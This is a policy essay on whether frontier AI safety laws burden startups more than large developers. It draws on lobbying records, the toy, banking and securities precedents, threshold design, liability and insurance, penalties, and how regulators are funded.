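Supporters of these rules answer that the rules exempt startups. Scott Wiener made this point to Andreessen Horowitz in 2024 while defending SB 1047 and its $100 million training-cost threshold. Anthropic made the same point about SB 53. Amodei told KQED that the bill struck a good balance partly because it distinguished between large and small companies, and that Anthropic didn't want "even just [to] be accused of stifling competition" (KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*).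 He added in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that startups are among the company's customers, so harming them would make no sense.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that frontier training runs would soon cost billions of dollars, so a computing threshold would apply to only five to ten of the world's biggest companies, and compliance would be a small part of their costs.

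This holds only if the threshold rises over time, as Belfield expects. SB 53's computing threshold doesn't rise automatically, so its revenue threshold protects startups better.

Belfield also describes possible later stages in which developers would need a regulator's approval before training or release, and would get advanced chips only if they complied. Stigler's argument is much stronger against such a system, because waiting for approval would hurt a startup more than an established developer. The established developer could also try to influence the approval standards. SB 53 requires no approval, so it creates neither problem.

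Startups that build on other companies' models have a different concern. In S&P Global's *Little tech braces for impact of state AI law patchwork* (2025), policy experts at Engine, which speaks for entrepreneurs, said New York's RAISE Act would make it harder for startups to build AI products. Later amendments removed most of the direct burden.

### What large developers say and how they lobby

The best evidence that frontier developers wanted a barrier is what they said in 2023. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. But The Nation reported in August 2024 that no major AI company supported SB 1047, which California took up that year.

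The table draws on the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) and *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a LessWrong forum post that openly criticizes the companies.

| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Federal override of state AI laws (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then said benefits probably outweighed costs | Supported | Opposed |
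| OpenAI | Opposed | Disputed | Supported |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | Trade group opposed | Supported |
| Meta | Lobbied against it | Mild praise after it passed | Supported |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported it | No public position | No public position |

The two sources disagree about whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. The post says it did. The institute lists no public stance for the company, but it quotes a letter that in practice opposed the bill by urging Governor Newsom to rely on federal and global rules instead of adding California's own.

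Apart from Anthropic and, for a time, Musk, these companies mostly tried to weaken or block the laws that Stigler's theory predicts they would want. The changes to SB 53 also count against the theory. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. A developer trying to hold back rivals would have preferred the lower threshold, because it would have imposed the full duties on those with $200 million in revenue.

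Some of the lobbying could still have hurt small firms by moving duties onto them. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI told EU officials in 2023 that models such as GPT-4 shouldn't face strict duties unless someone adapted them for specific uses. Google DeepMind argued that the law should target downstream applications. The firms that adapt models are often startups, so such rules would burden them more than a safety law for frontier developers would. The EU rejected part of this lobbying by putting duties on general-purpose models too.

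Research on regulatory capture mostly finds pressure for weak rules. In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of the three said developers weren't trying to keep rivals out yet because their products weren't commercially successful. Another thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

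The first of those reasons is out of date, since OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025. Wei and colleagues also report a subtler route to capture that a former congressional staffer described. A large company can ask lawmakers to require what it already does, which costs it little and forces competitors to catch up. Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits that description because Anthropic already published a safety framework, but competitors below the law's revenue threshold don't have to catch up.

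Startups can seek favours too. Two of the experts mentioned Mistral, a French AI startup. Its co-founder, a former government official, lobbied for an exemption from the EU AI Act.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, found 249 examples of capture in 100 articles about four AI policy events. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common types. The count is based on what journalists covered, so it doesn't measure which lobbying worked, and it includes breaking existing laws as a form of capture. Still, it fits the pattern in the table better than a campaign for tough rules would. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, also says large technology firms have often exploited existing rules rather than sought new barriers. That could change, since *Law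 Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that lawmakers who don't understand a fast-moving technology turn for advice to the companies that dominate it.

Large developers have more money to spend on influence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Their average of $2.5 million each would be most of a year's revenue for a startup that takes in $3 million. Meta spent $5.9 million, Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

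Election spending is larger still. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers and a few wealthy individuals, including Altman, Andreessen and Horowitz, had given more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms. That is about 320 times the highest estimate of what one developer's first-year paperwork would cost under New York's original bill. The donors evidently care about more than the cost of complying with today's safety laws.

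Much of the money goes through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that OpenAI's president and the company's investors funded Leading the Future. Andreessen Horowitz is another main backer, so the leading advocate of "Little Tech" and the president of a frontier developer are paying for the same campaign. A rival network, Public First, supports tighter rules and received $1 million from Amodei. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on the race of Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act.

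The spending didn't reliably win elections. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November.

### Toy testing after the Mattel recalls

A safety law can help the company that prompted it, as happened in the US toy industry. In 2007, Mattel recalled toys with lead paint. Congress responded in August 2008 with a law that required companies of every size to have outside laboratories test their children's products.

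A laboratory charges per design, so the fee is the same however many toys the maker sells. A hypothetical $500 fee would equal 12.5 percent of sales for a craftsman who sells 200 wooden trains at $20 each, but 0.0025 percent for Mattel if it sold a million toys of one design at the same price.

Mattel also avoided having to use outside laboratories. *Plastic Politics*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, says the company spent $1 million lobbying for a provision that let manufacturers use their own "firewalled" laboratories. The Consumer Product Safety Commission "quietly" approved Mattel's request in 2009, as Claims Journal (2009) put it. According to Reason, this happened just as smaller makers had to start paying outside testers. The commission approved two more Mattel laboratories in April 2010, Kerr (2010) reported in *Mattel can use own labs for safety tests*.

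Any manufacturer could apply under the provision, but it had to protect its testers from pressure and show that its laboratory was at least as good as an outside one. Only a company big enough to own a laboratory could benefit. A small toy maker quoted by the Handmade Toy Alliance said the law was "nearly impossible for small businesses like mine" while Mattel got "let off the hook".

Congress eased the law for small manufacturers in August 2011, three years after passing it. Those with no more than $1 million in revenue could skip some outside tests on products made in runs of up to 7,500, though they still had to meet the safety limits and pay for lead-paint tests. According to CPSC's *Regulatory Flexibility Act Review of Testing and Labeling Regulations*, small firms later told the commission that its steps to cut testing costs had worked, but some still wanted more guidance and exemptions.

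The most important difference here is that frontier safety laws exempted small firms from the start. The EU's rules for high-risk AI are a closer match because they put duties on each product regardless of the maker's size. The toy law is still a useful warning about audits. If Illinois let a developer with $20 billion in revenue use its own safety team as the independent auditor the state requires, while one with $600 million had to hire an outside firm, it would give the larger developer the same kind of advantage Mattel got under the toy law.

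### Bank rules after the financial crisis

After the 2008 crisis, Congress tied bank rules to size. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, banks with at least $50 billion in assets faced the strictest duties, such as plans for their own orderly closure. Some other rules started at $10 billion. The smallest banks were exempt from all of these but still had to follow many other rules, such as those against money laundering.

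Small banks still report heavy compliance costs. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reported in a 2016 article, using a survey of community banks, that compliance spending averaged 8.7 percent of non-interest expenses at banks with less than $100 million in assets and 2.9 percent at those with $1 billion to $10 billion. Exempting small firms from one law evidently does little to reduce the cost of complying with others. An AI startup that SB 53 doesn't cover likewise still has to comply with copyright and privacy law.

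A 2013 Minneapolis Fed study estimated that if new rules forced very small banks, with up to $50 million in assets, to hire two more people, another third of them would become unprofitable. The study assumed the extra hiring and did not measure what Dodd-Frank cost.

Banks may also overstate their costs. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023) estimated the cost of Dodd-Frank from how many banks stayed just below its size thresholds, since a bank will give up growth only if crossing a threshold would cost it more. Their estimates were substantial but well below the costs banks reported. AI firms may exaggerate their costs in surveys in the same way.

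Bank rules resemble frontier safety laws more than toy rules do. In both fields, a few very large firms could do damage far beyond their own customers, and thresholds put the strictest duties on them. But size is a better guide to danger in banking than in AI, because a bigger bank usually does more harm when it fails, while an AI developer can have a dangerous model and hardly any revenue.

Banking also shows how firms can weaken a threshold. In 2015, Greg Becker, the head of Silicon Valley Bank, asked Congress to raise the $50 billion threshold, saying banks like his posed little risk. In 2018, Congress raised it to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply some rules from $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve partly blamed the looser rules in its review of the failure. Stricter rules might not have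 saved the bank, because the stress tests of the time didn't focus on the sharp rise in interest rates that hurt it.

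## Designs that tie duties to risk and not to legal resources

Bank rules measure size by assets, but AI has no obvious equivalent, so lawmakers must first choose what a threshold should measure. They can also protect small firms, or reach large ones, by changing how penalties work, how much compliance costs and who pays for enforcement.

### What a threshold should measure

Governor Newsom requested *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in the month he vetoed SB 1047. The report compares several kinds of threshold by when a developer will know the relevant figure, how hard the figure is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. The table applies these criteria to the main options.

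| Measure | When the developer knows it | Can outsiders check it? | Risky developer it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Partly, through data-centre operators | One with a small, efficient model |
| Capability tests | After training | Yes, with access to the model | One that avoids testing |
| Company revenue | At the end of the year | Yes, from audited accounts | A well-funded lab with no sales |
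| Company spending on AI research | Roughly, from its budget | Only with access to its accounts | One that builds a strong model cheaply |
| Number of users | After release | Partly | An open-weight developer, which can't count them |

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is the most common measure in AI laws. Caputo (2025) notes that it was meant to keep the burden off users and on the big companies best able to bear it. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that compute has become a poor guide to danger. Their example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that SB 1047 almost certainly wouldn't have covered, even though it outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding by reasoning at length before answering.

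Compute is also hard to count. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier point, and lawmakers have to decide whether that computing counts. If two states decide differently, the same model could be covered in one and exempt in the other. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute works best as a quick first filter for picking out models that need a closer look.

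Capability tests come closest to measuring danger. However, the results arrive after training, too late for any duty about how the developer trains the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if dangerous results trigger regulation, developers have a reason not to test for them. A law could avoid this by requiring the test for every model above a low compute threshold.

The number of users measures how many people a fault could affect. The EU AI Act uses it to supplement a compute threshold. The Commission can designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk, and one criterion is whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to risky models that fall below these numbers.

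### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply frontier rules to companies based on their spending. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They expect frontier rules to apply to five to ten American firms. Ball later joined OpenAI, which would presumably be one of them.

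This approach covers risks that have little to do with any single model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a foreign government stealing a training method. It also avoids arguments over whether an updated model counts as a new one. Unlike a revenue threshold, it covers a lab that has raised billions but sells nothing.

Bommasani and colleagues call generic company-level thresholds "generally undesirable", mainly because measures such as head count would miss an AI developer with few staff and catch a huge company that is only experimenting with AI. A threshold based on AI research spending avoids both problems. Their other example, DeepSeek, is a stronger objection to a spending threshold, because it showed that a fairly small company can build an influential and possibly risky model. Seven training runs at SB 53's compute threshold would cost about $980 million in computing,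 so a frugal lab could train several very large models a year without spending $1 billion.

A company might also split its research among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. They admit that "we do not have any very good answer" to the problem of dangerous models from companies behind the frontier.

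Section 10 of India's data protection act lets the government designate a company or class of companies as "significant data fiduciaries" instead of setting a fixed threshold. The government bases this decision on factors such as how much personal data the companies process, how sensitive the data is and the risk to people's rights. Designated companies must appoint an India-based data protection officer and an independent auditor, and carry out regular impact assessments. The government can also exempt startups from some of the act's ordinary duties.

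Government designation can cover a small company with unusually sensitive data, and a company can't avoid it by staying just under a numerical threshold. But a startup can't tell in advance whether the government will name it, and a large company can lobby to stay off the list.

The better designs therefore use more than one measure. A company-wide threshold suits expensive duties such as annual audits, because it limits them to firms that can pay. But a capability test works better for deciding whether a particular model can be released, since a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's.

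### How firms behave near a size threshold

The best-known evidence on size thresholds comes from France, where many labour laws start to apply at 50 employees. The duties include a works council, profit-sharing and tighter limits on layoffs, according to Banque de France. In French tax returns, far more firms report 49 employees than 50.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used that pattern in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* to estimate what the laws cost. They found that the laws were equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour and cost France 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Workers lost the most, and small firms were the main winners. Alvero and colleagues later used a similar approach to estimate what Dodd-Frank cost banks.

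Other economists get much smaller estimates. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2014) puts the cost of crossing the same threshold at about one year of an average employee's salary, plus a payroll tax of 0.04 percent. In the paper's model, removing the rules would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3 percent.

Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, question whether the firms were really staying small. They counted employees from payroll records, which are harder to manipulate than tax returns, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that under-reported their staff rose from about 50 to 70 percent around the threshold. The share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, jumped from about 25 to 60 percent once the firm declared more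 than 49 employees. Many firms had apparently grown past 50 without reporting it, so the estimates based on tax returns probably overstate how much growth France lost.

In the US, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to check their internal financial controls and have an auditor confirm the result. Such audits cost small companies more relative to their revenue. Among companies filing these reports in 2004, median audit fees were 1.14 percent of revenue for the smallest and 0.13 percent for the largest, according to figures in RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs*. Regulators repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies whose outside shareholders held less than $75 million in shares, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor's check.

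Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that some companies tried to stay below $75 million by investing less, paying more cash to shareholders and reducing the number of shares held by outsiders. They also disclosed more bad news in the second quarter, which ends on the day used to set a company's status for the year.

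The effect was real but fairly small. In public filings from 1993 to 2015, Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, found 151 more observations just below the threshold than the 1,121 expected, an excess of 13 percent. The excess almost vanished after 2009. Dharmapala cautions that companies may have stopped trying to stay below the threshold because shrinking is expensive, not because complying with the rules is cheap. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, used similar clustering to estimate that a range of disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company 4.1 percent of its market value.

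Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, calculated that the exemption saved small companies $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, but that misreporting of their internal controls cost $719 million.

An AI law can avoid some of these problems. Averaging revenue over three years would make it harder for a company to dip below a threshold just for the measurement date, and phasing in duties between, say, $500 million and $1 billion in revenue would remove the sudden jump in cost. The French data also suggest that regulators should check the number a company reports against records it can't easily change, such as bills from a cloud provider. Bommasani and colleagues cite a New York law that let companies decide whether it applied to them, and many did nothing.

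### Small developers with dangerous models

A size exemption is riskiest when a small lab releases a capable open-weight model, which other people can then modify. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) notes that SB 1047 would have covered a modified version of a large model if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that much computing costs about $42 million. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that computing, so no practical compute threshold would cover someone who only wants to do that.

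Lawsuits don't solve the problem either. A company can't lose more than it owns, so if it could cause harm far greater than its assets, it has too little reason to be careful or to avoid the risky activity altogether. The economist Steven Shavell made this argument in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in harm, and a $1 million safeguard would cut that chance to 0.2 percent. The safeguard prevents $8 million in expected harm, so it is worth buying. The table shows the same choice for two developers who would be liable for the harm.

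| | Lab with $10 million in assets | Developer with $20 billion in assets |
|---|---|---|
| Most it could pay | $10 million | The full $1 billion |
| Expected payment without the safeguard | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Expected payment with the safeguard | $20,000 | $2 million |
| Saving from the safeguard | $80,000 | $8 million |
| Cost of the safeguard | $1 million | $1 million |

In this example, only the large developer buys the safeguard, because the purchase pays off only for a company with at least $125 million in assets. Raising the damages or adding a fine wouldn't change the small lab's decision, because the lab would still have only $10 million to lose.

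Lawmakers could require the lab to insure against the full $1 billion. If the risk is annual, an insurer would have to charge at least $10 million a year to cover its expected losses without the safeguard, but could charge $2 million with it. The lab would then have good reason to spend $1 million on the safeguard.

But a $2 million annual premium is a fifth of the lab's assets. Unlike an audit fee, it reflects harm the lab would otherwise impose on other people, so there is a fair case for making the lab pay it. The stronger objection is that nobody knows the true odds. With no history of AI catastrophes to work from, insurers might charge several times the expected loss or refuse to sell cover, which would shut out careful new companies along with careless ones. O'Keefe and Frazier cite work by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who draw on the record of cybersecurity to argue that liability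 and insurance won't be enough.

A smaller insurance requirement is cheaper but may achieve little. If the lab had to carry only $50 million in cover, it would save less than half of what it spent on the safeguard. AI developers could also share a pool, as American nuclear operators do. Those operators buy private insurance and must contribute to a common fund if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. However, large AI developers would be covering their competitors' risks and might want a say in who can join.

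When the possible harm far exceeds a lab's assets and insurance is unavailable, requiring a test before release works better than liability, because it doesn't depend on the lab being able to pay for the harm afterwards.

### Penalties that delay can't shrink

A fine based only on turnover would be zero for a lab with no sales, which is a weakness of the EU's cap for small firms. If the law used the larger of turnover and AI spending, a 3 percent maximum would be $30 million for a lab that spends $1 billion of investors' money a year on AI.

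Large fines also lose value during long appeals, as Europe's uncollected privacy fines have. Charging interest at the market rate would remove the gain from delay. A company would then benefit from appealing only if it had a real chance of winning. Even a 10 percent chance of cancelling a €1.2 billion fine is worth €120 million, so interest would discourage hopeless appeals but not reasonable ones.

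Interest doesn't help a small firm whose fine is too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Such a firm needs either a cheap review by someone independent of the regulator or a rule that the regulator pays the firm's legal costs if the firm wins.

A stricter option is to require companies that appeal a fine to either pay it provisionally or provide a bank guarantee, as the EU does in competition cases. This protects the regulator if the company later runs out of money. But a startup with €400,000 in the bank would have to lock up a quarter of its cash to contest a €100,000 fine. Lawmakers could limit the requirement to fines above, say, €10 million and charge interest on smaller fines while they are under appeal.

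Orders to change conduct, like the one California wants against OpenAI, may matter more to a rich developer than a fine, but they need a serious penalty for disobedience. The Amsterdam court set xAI's penalty at €100,000 a day. At that rate, a developer with €20 billion in annual revenue could disobey an order for a whole year and lose less than 0.2 percent of its revenue. Orders also need regulators who can tell whether the company has obeyed, and they come too late once a developer has released a model's weights.

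### Lowering the fixed part of the cost

Some rules will still cover many small firms, so lawmakers should also try to make those rules cheaper to follow. The most direct way is to avoid repeating work. For example, a regulator can publish a standard form that several states can accept. Bommasani and colleagues think companies already have much of the information that governments want, so a good reporting system could keep the extra cost low.

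Companies may fill in standard forms without making anything safer, though, and large developers may try to shape the forms around their own practices.

Developers can share safety tests too. Checking whether a model would help someone make a pathogen relies heavily on human experts, which O'Keefe and Frazier say could be manageable for a large firm but prohibitive for a small one. If a good set of tests cost $2 million to build, a public institute could pay for it, or 20 labs could split the bill and pay $100,000 each. Whoever runs the tests would have to keep them secret and replace them regularly so that developers couldn't train their models to pass.

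Another way to avoid repeated work is to put duties on the company that trains the model. Imagine that 2,000 startups build on one model and each would spend $20,000 testing it for the same dangers, for a total of $40 million. If the developer tested it once for $5 million and passed on the whole cost, each startup would pay $2,500. The developer's testing would probably also be better. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that users can rarely detect a dangerous tendency that a model picked up in training.

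They criticise a Texas bill, HB 1709, for putting much of the burden on users instead. They argue that its broad definition of a decision might have required a small business that advertised a job on social media to write an assessment of the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisement. But they also say the bill exempted users that the government classes as small businesses, so the example works better for a mid-sized employer.

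Developers can't carry out every duty themselves. For example, whether a hiring tool is biased depends on the jobs, the applicants and the startup's own changes, none of which the developer controls. Developers can use contracts to shift duties back to customers, as the EU and Colorado rules allow. A law could require developers to give business customers their safety test results regardless of the contract's terms. Some developers might then refuse customers in sensitive fields, which would leave those startups without a supplier.

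### Automated compliance

AI may reduce compliance costs further. O'Keefe, who tends to favour AI regulation, and Frazier, who tends to oppose it, expect AI systems to take over much of the work, such as running safety tests, tracking new laws, writing reports and answering regulators (Institute for Law & AI, January 2026). This would help small firms most, since fixed costs are hardest for them to bear.

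They propose that some laws take effect only once this technology is good enough. Their example is a law against exporting the weights of models that cost more than $10 million to train and could help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce found that a tool could identify such models with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1 percent each. The tool would have to be available to every covered firm on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per test, which is at most 0.1 percent of the training cost.

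A compute or revenue threshold exempts small firms, whereas this trigger would limit the cost for everyone it covers. That makes it attractive for rules that have to include small developers. It would also encourage companies to build the tools, since they would know there would be buyers.

The main danger is that a model might be able to help make a pathogen before any tool can reliably detect that ability, and the law would not yet apply. O'Keefe and Frazier accept this, and say the choice depends on whether lawmakers worry more about acting too early or too late. For catastrophic risks, it would be safer to set a date by which the law takes effect even if the tool isn't ready, with public money to help small labs pay for manual tests.

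Some burdens would remain. AI can't shorten a required waiting period, guard a data centre or replace tests that depend on human participants. The $10,000 limit covers only the test. If a small lab's model fails, the lab can't export the weights, which could cost it far more than the paperwork. O'Keefe and Frazier also mention the risk that someone could use the testing tool to train a model to be better at making pathogens.

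### Regulators that can afford large cases

None of these designs will constrain large developers if the regulator can't afford to enforce the rules against them. An agency with few lawyers has good reason to pursue small defendants who settle quickly, as many did in the FTC's first AI cases. Limiting the heaviest duties to a few companies helps, because the agency can concentrate its experts on those companies.

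A regulator still needs money. An earlier version of a California bill would have created a board to set standards for children's AI products, and O'Keefe and Frazier report that it would have cost the state $7.5 million to $15 million a year. Fines are an unreliable way to raise that much, because at SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation, the state would need to collect up to 15 maximum fines every year. A levy on the largest developers would be steadier. If five of them had combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.05 percent would raise $50 million, enough for 200 staff at $250,000 each. But a regulator that depends on five companies for its budget may hesitate to upset them, so the legislature should fix the rate in law.

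Another proposal is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body with legal powers, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. In the version described in Lawfare, every frontier developer would have to follow its rules, and a company could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Such a body could pay for technical experts more easily than most agencies can. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate frontier risks. One risk is that the industry would control its own regulator. Giving such a body power over small developers would also be risky, since their largest competitors might write the rules.

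Regulators also need a standard to enforce. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects that no law requires developers' safety practices to be adequate to the risks. This is more accurate for US law than for the EU AI Act, which requires developers of the largest models to reduce serious risks. Without such a standard, even a well-funded agency can do little more than check whether a company kept its own promises.

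### Three actors under these designs

Suppose a startup with ten staff and €3 million in revenue sells a hiring tool built on a large developer's model. Under these rules, the developer would test the model for dangers such as help with weapons. The startup would check its own tool for bias, tell applicants how it works and keep records on a standard form. By the 2021 EU estimate, a firm this size would spend 6 to 8 percent of its revenue on compliance in the first year. If the standard form and the developer's documents halved that, the cost would be noticeable but manageable. The startup would also get time to correct an honest mistake before facing a fine, which would be limited to a small share of revenue. The rules wouldn't protect it from a private lawsuit like the one against Ross.

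The next example is a lab with 20 staff, $40 million in cash and no revenue that wants to release the weights of a model it trained for $15 million. It would fall below every company-wide threshold, so it would owe no annual audits or lengthy safety framework. But it would have to pass a capability test before release, because nobody could undo the release and the lab couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe. The test would cost $10,000, less than 0.1 percent of what the lab spent on training. The testers should also try to remove the model's safeguards, since people who download the model will do the same and most of them will never report to a regulator.

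If the model passed, the lab could publish it. If it failed, the lab could not publish it but could still sell access through its own servers, where it can monitor use and switch the model off. That restriction would be a heavy burden for a company built around open weights. A large developer with the same model would face the same restriction but could better afford the lost business.

Almost any threshold would cover a frontier developer with $20 billion in revenue, so the choice of measure hardly matters to it, but enforcement does. It would face annual outside audits and fines based on turnover, with interest added during any appeal. A 0.05 percent levy would cost it $10 million a year and help pay for the regulator's side of a long court case. If a regulator had to suspend one of its models, the order should let customers keep using an older, safer version where possible, so that startups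 built on the model don't lose their only product overnight.
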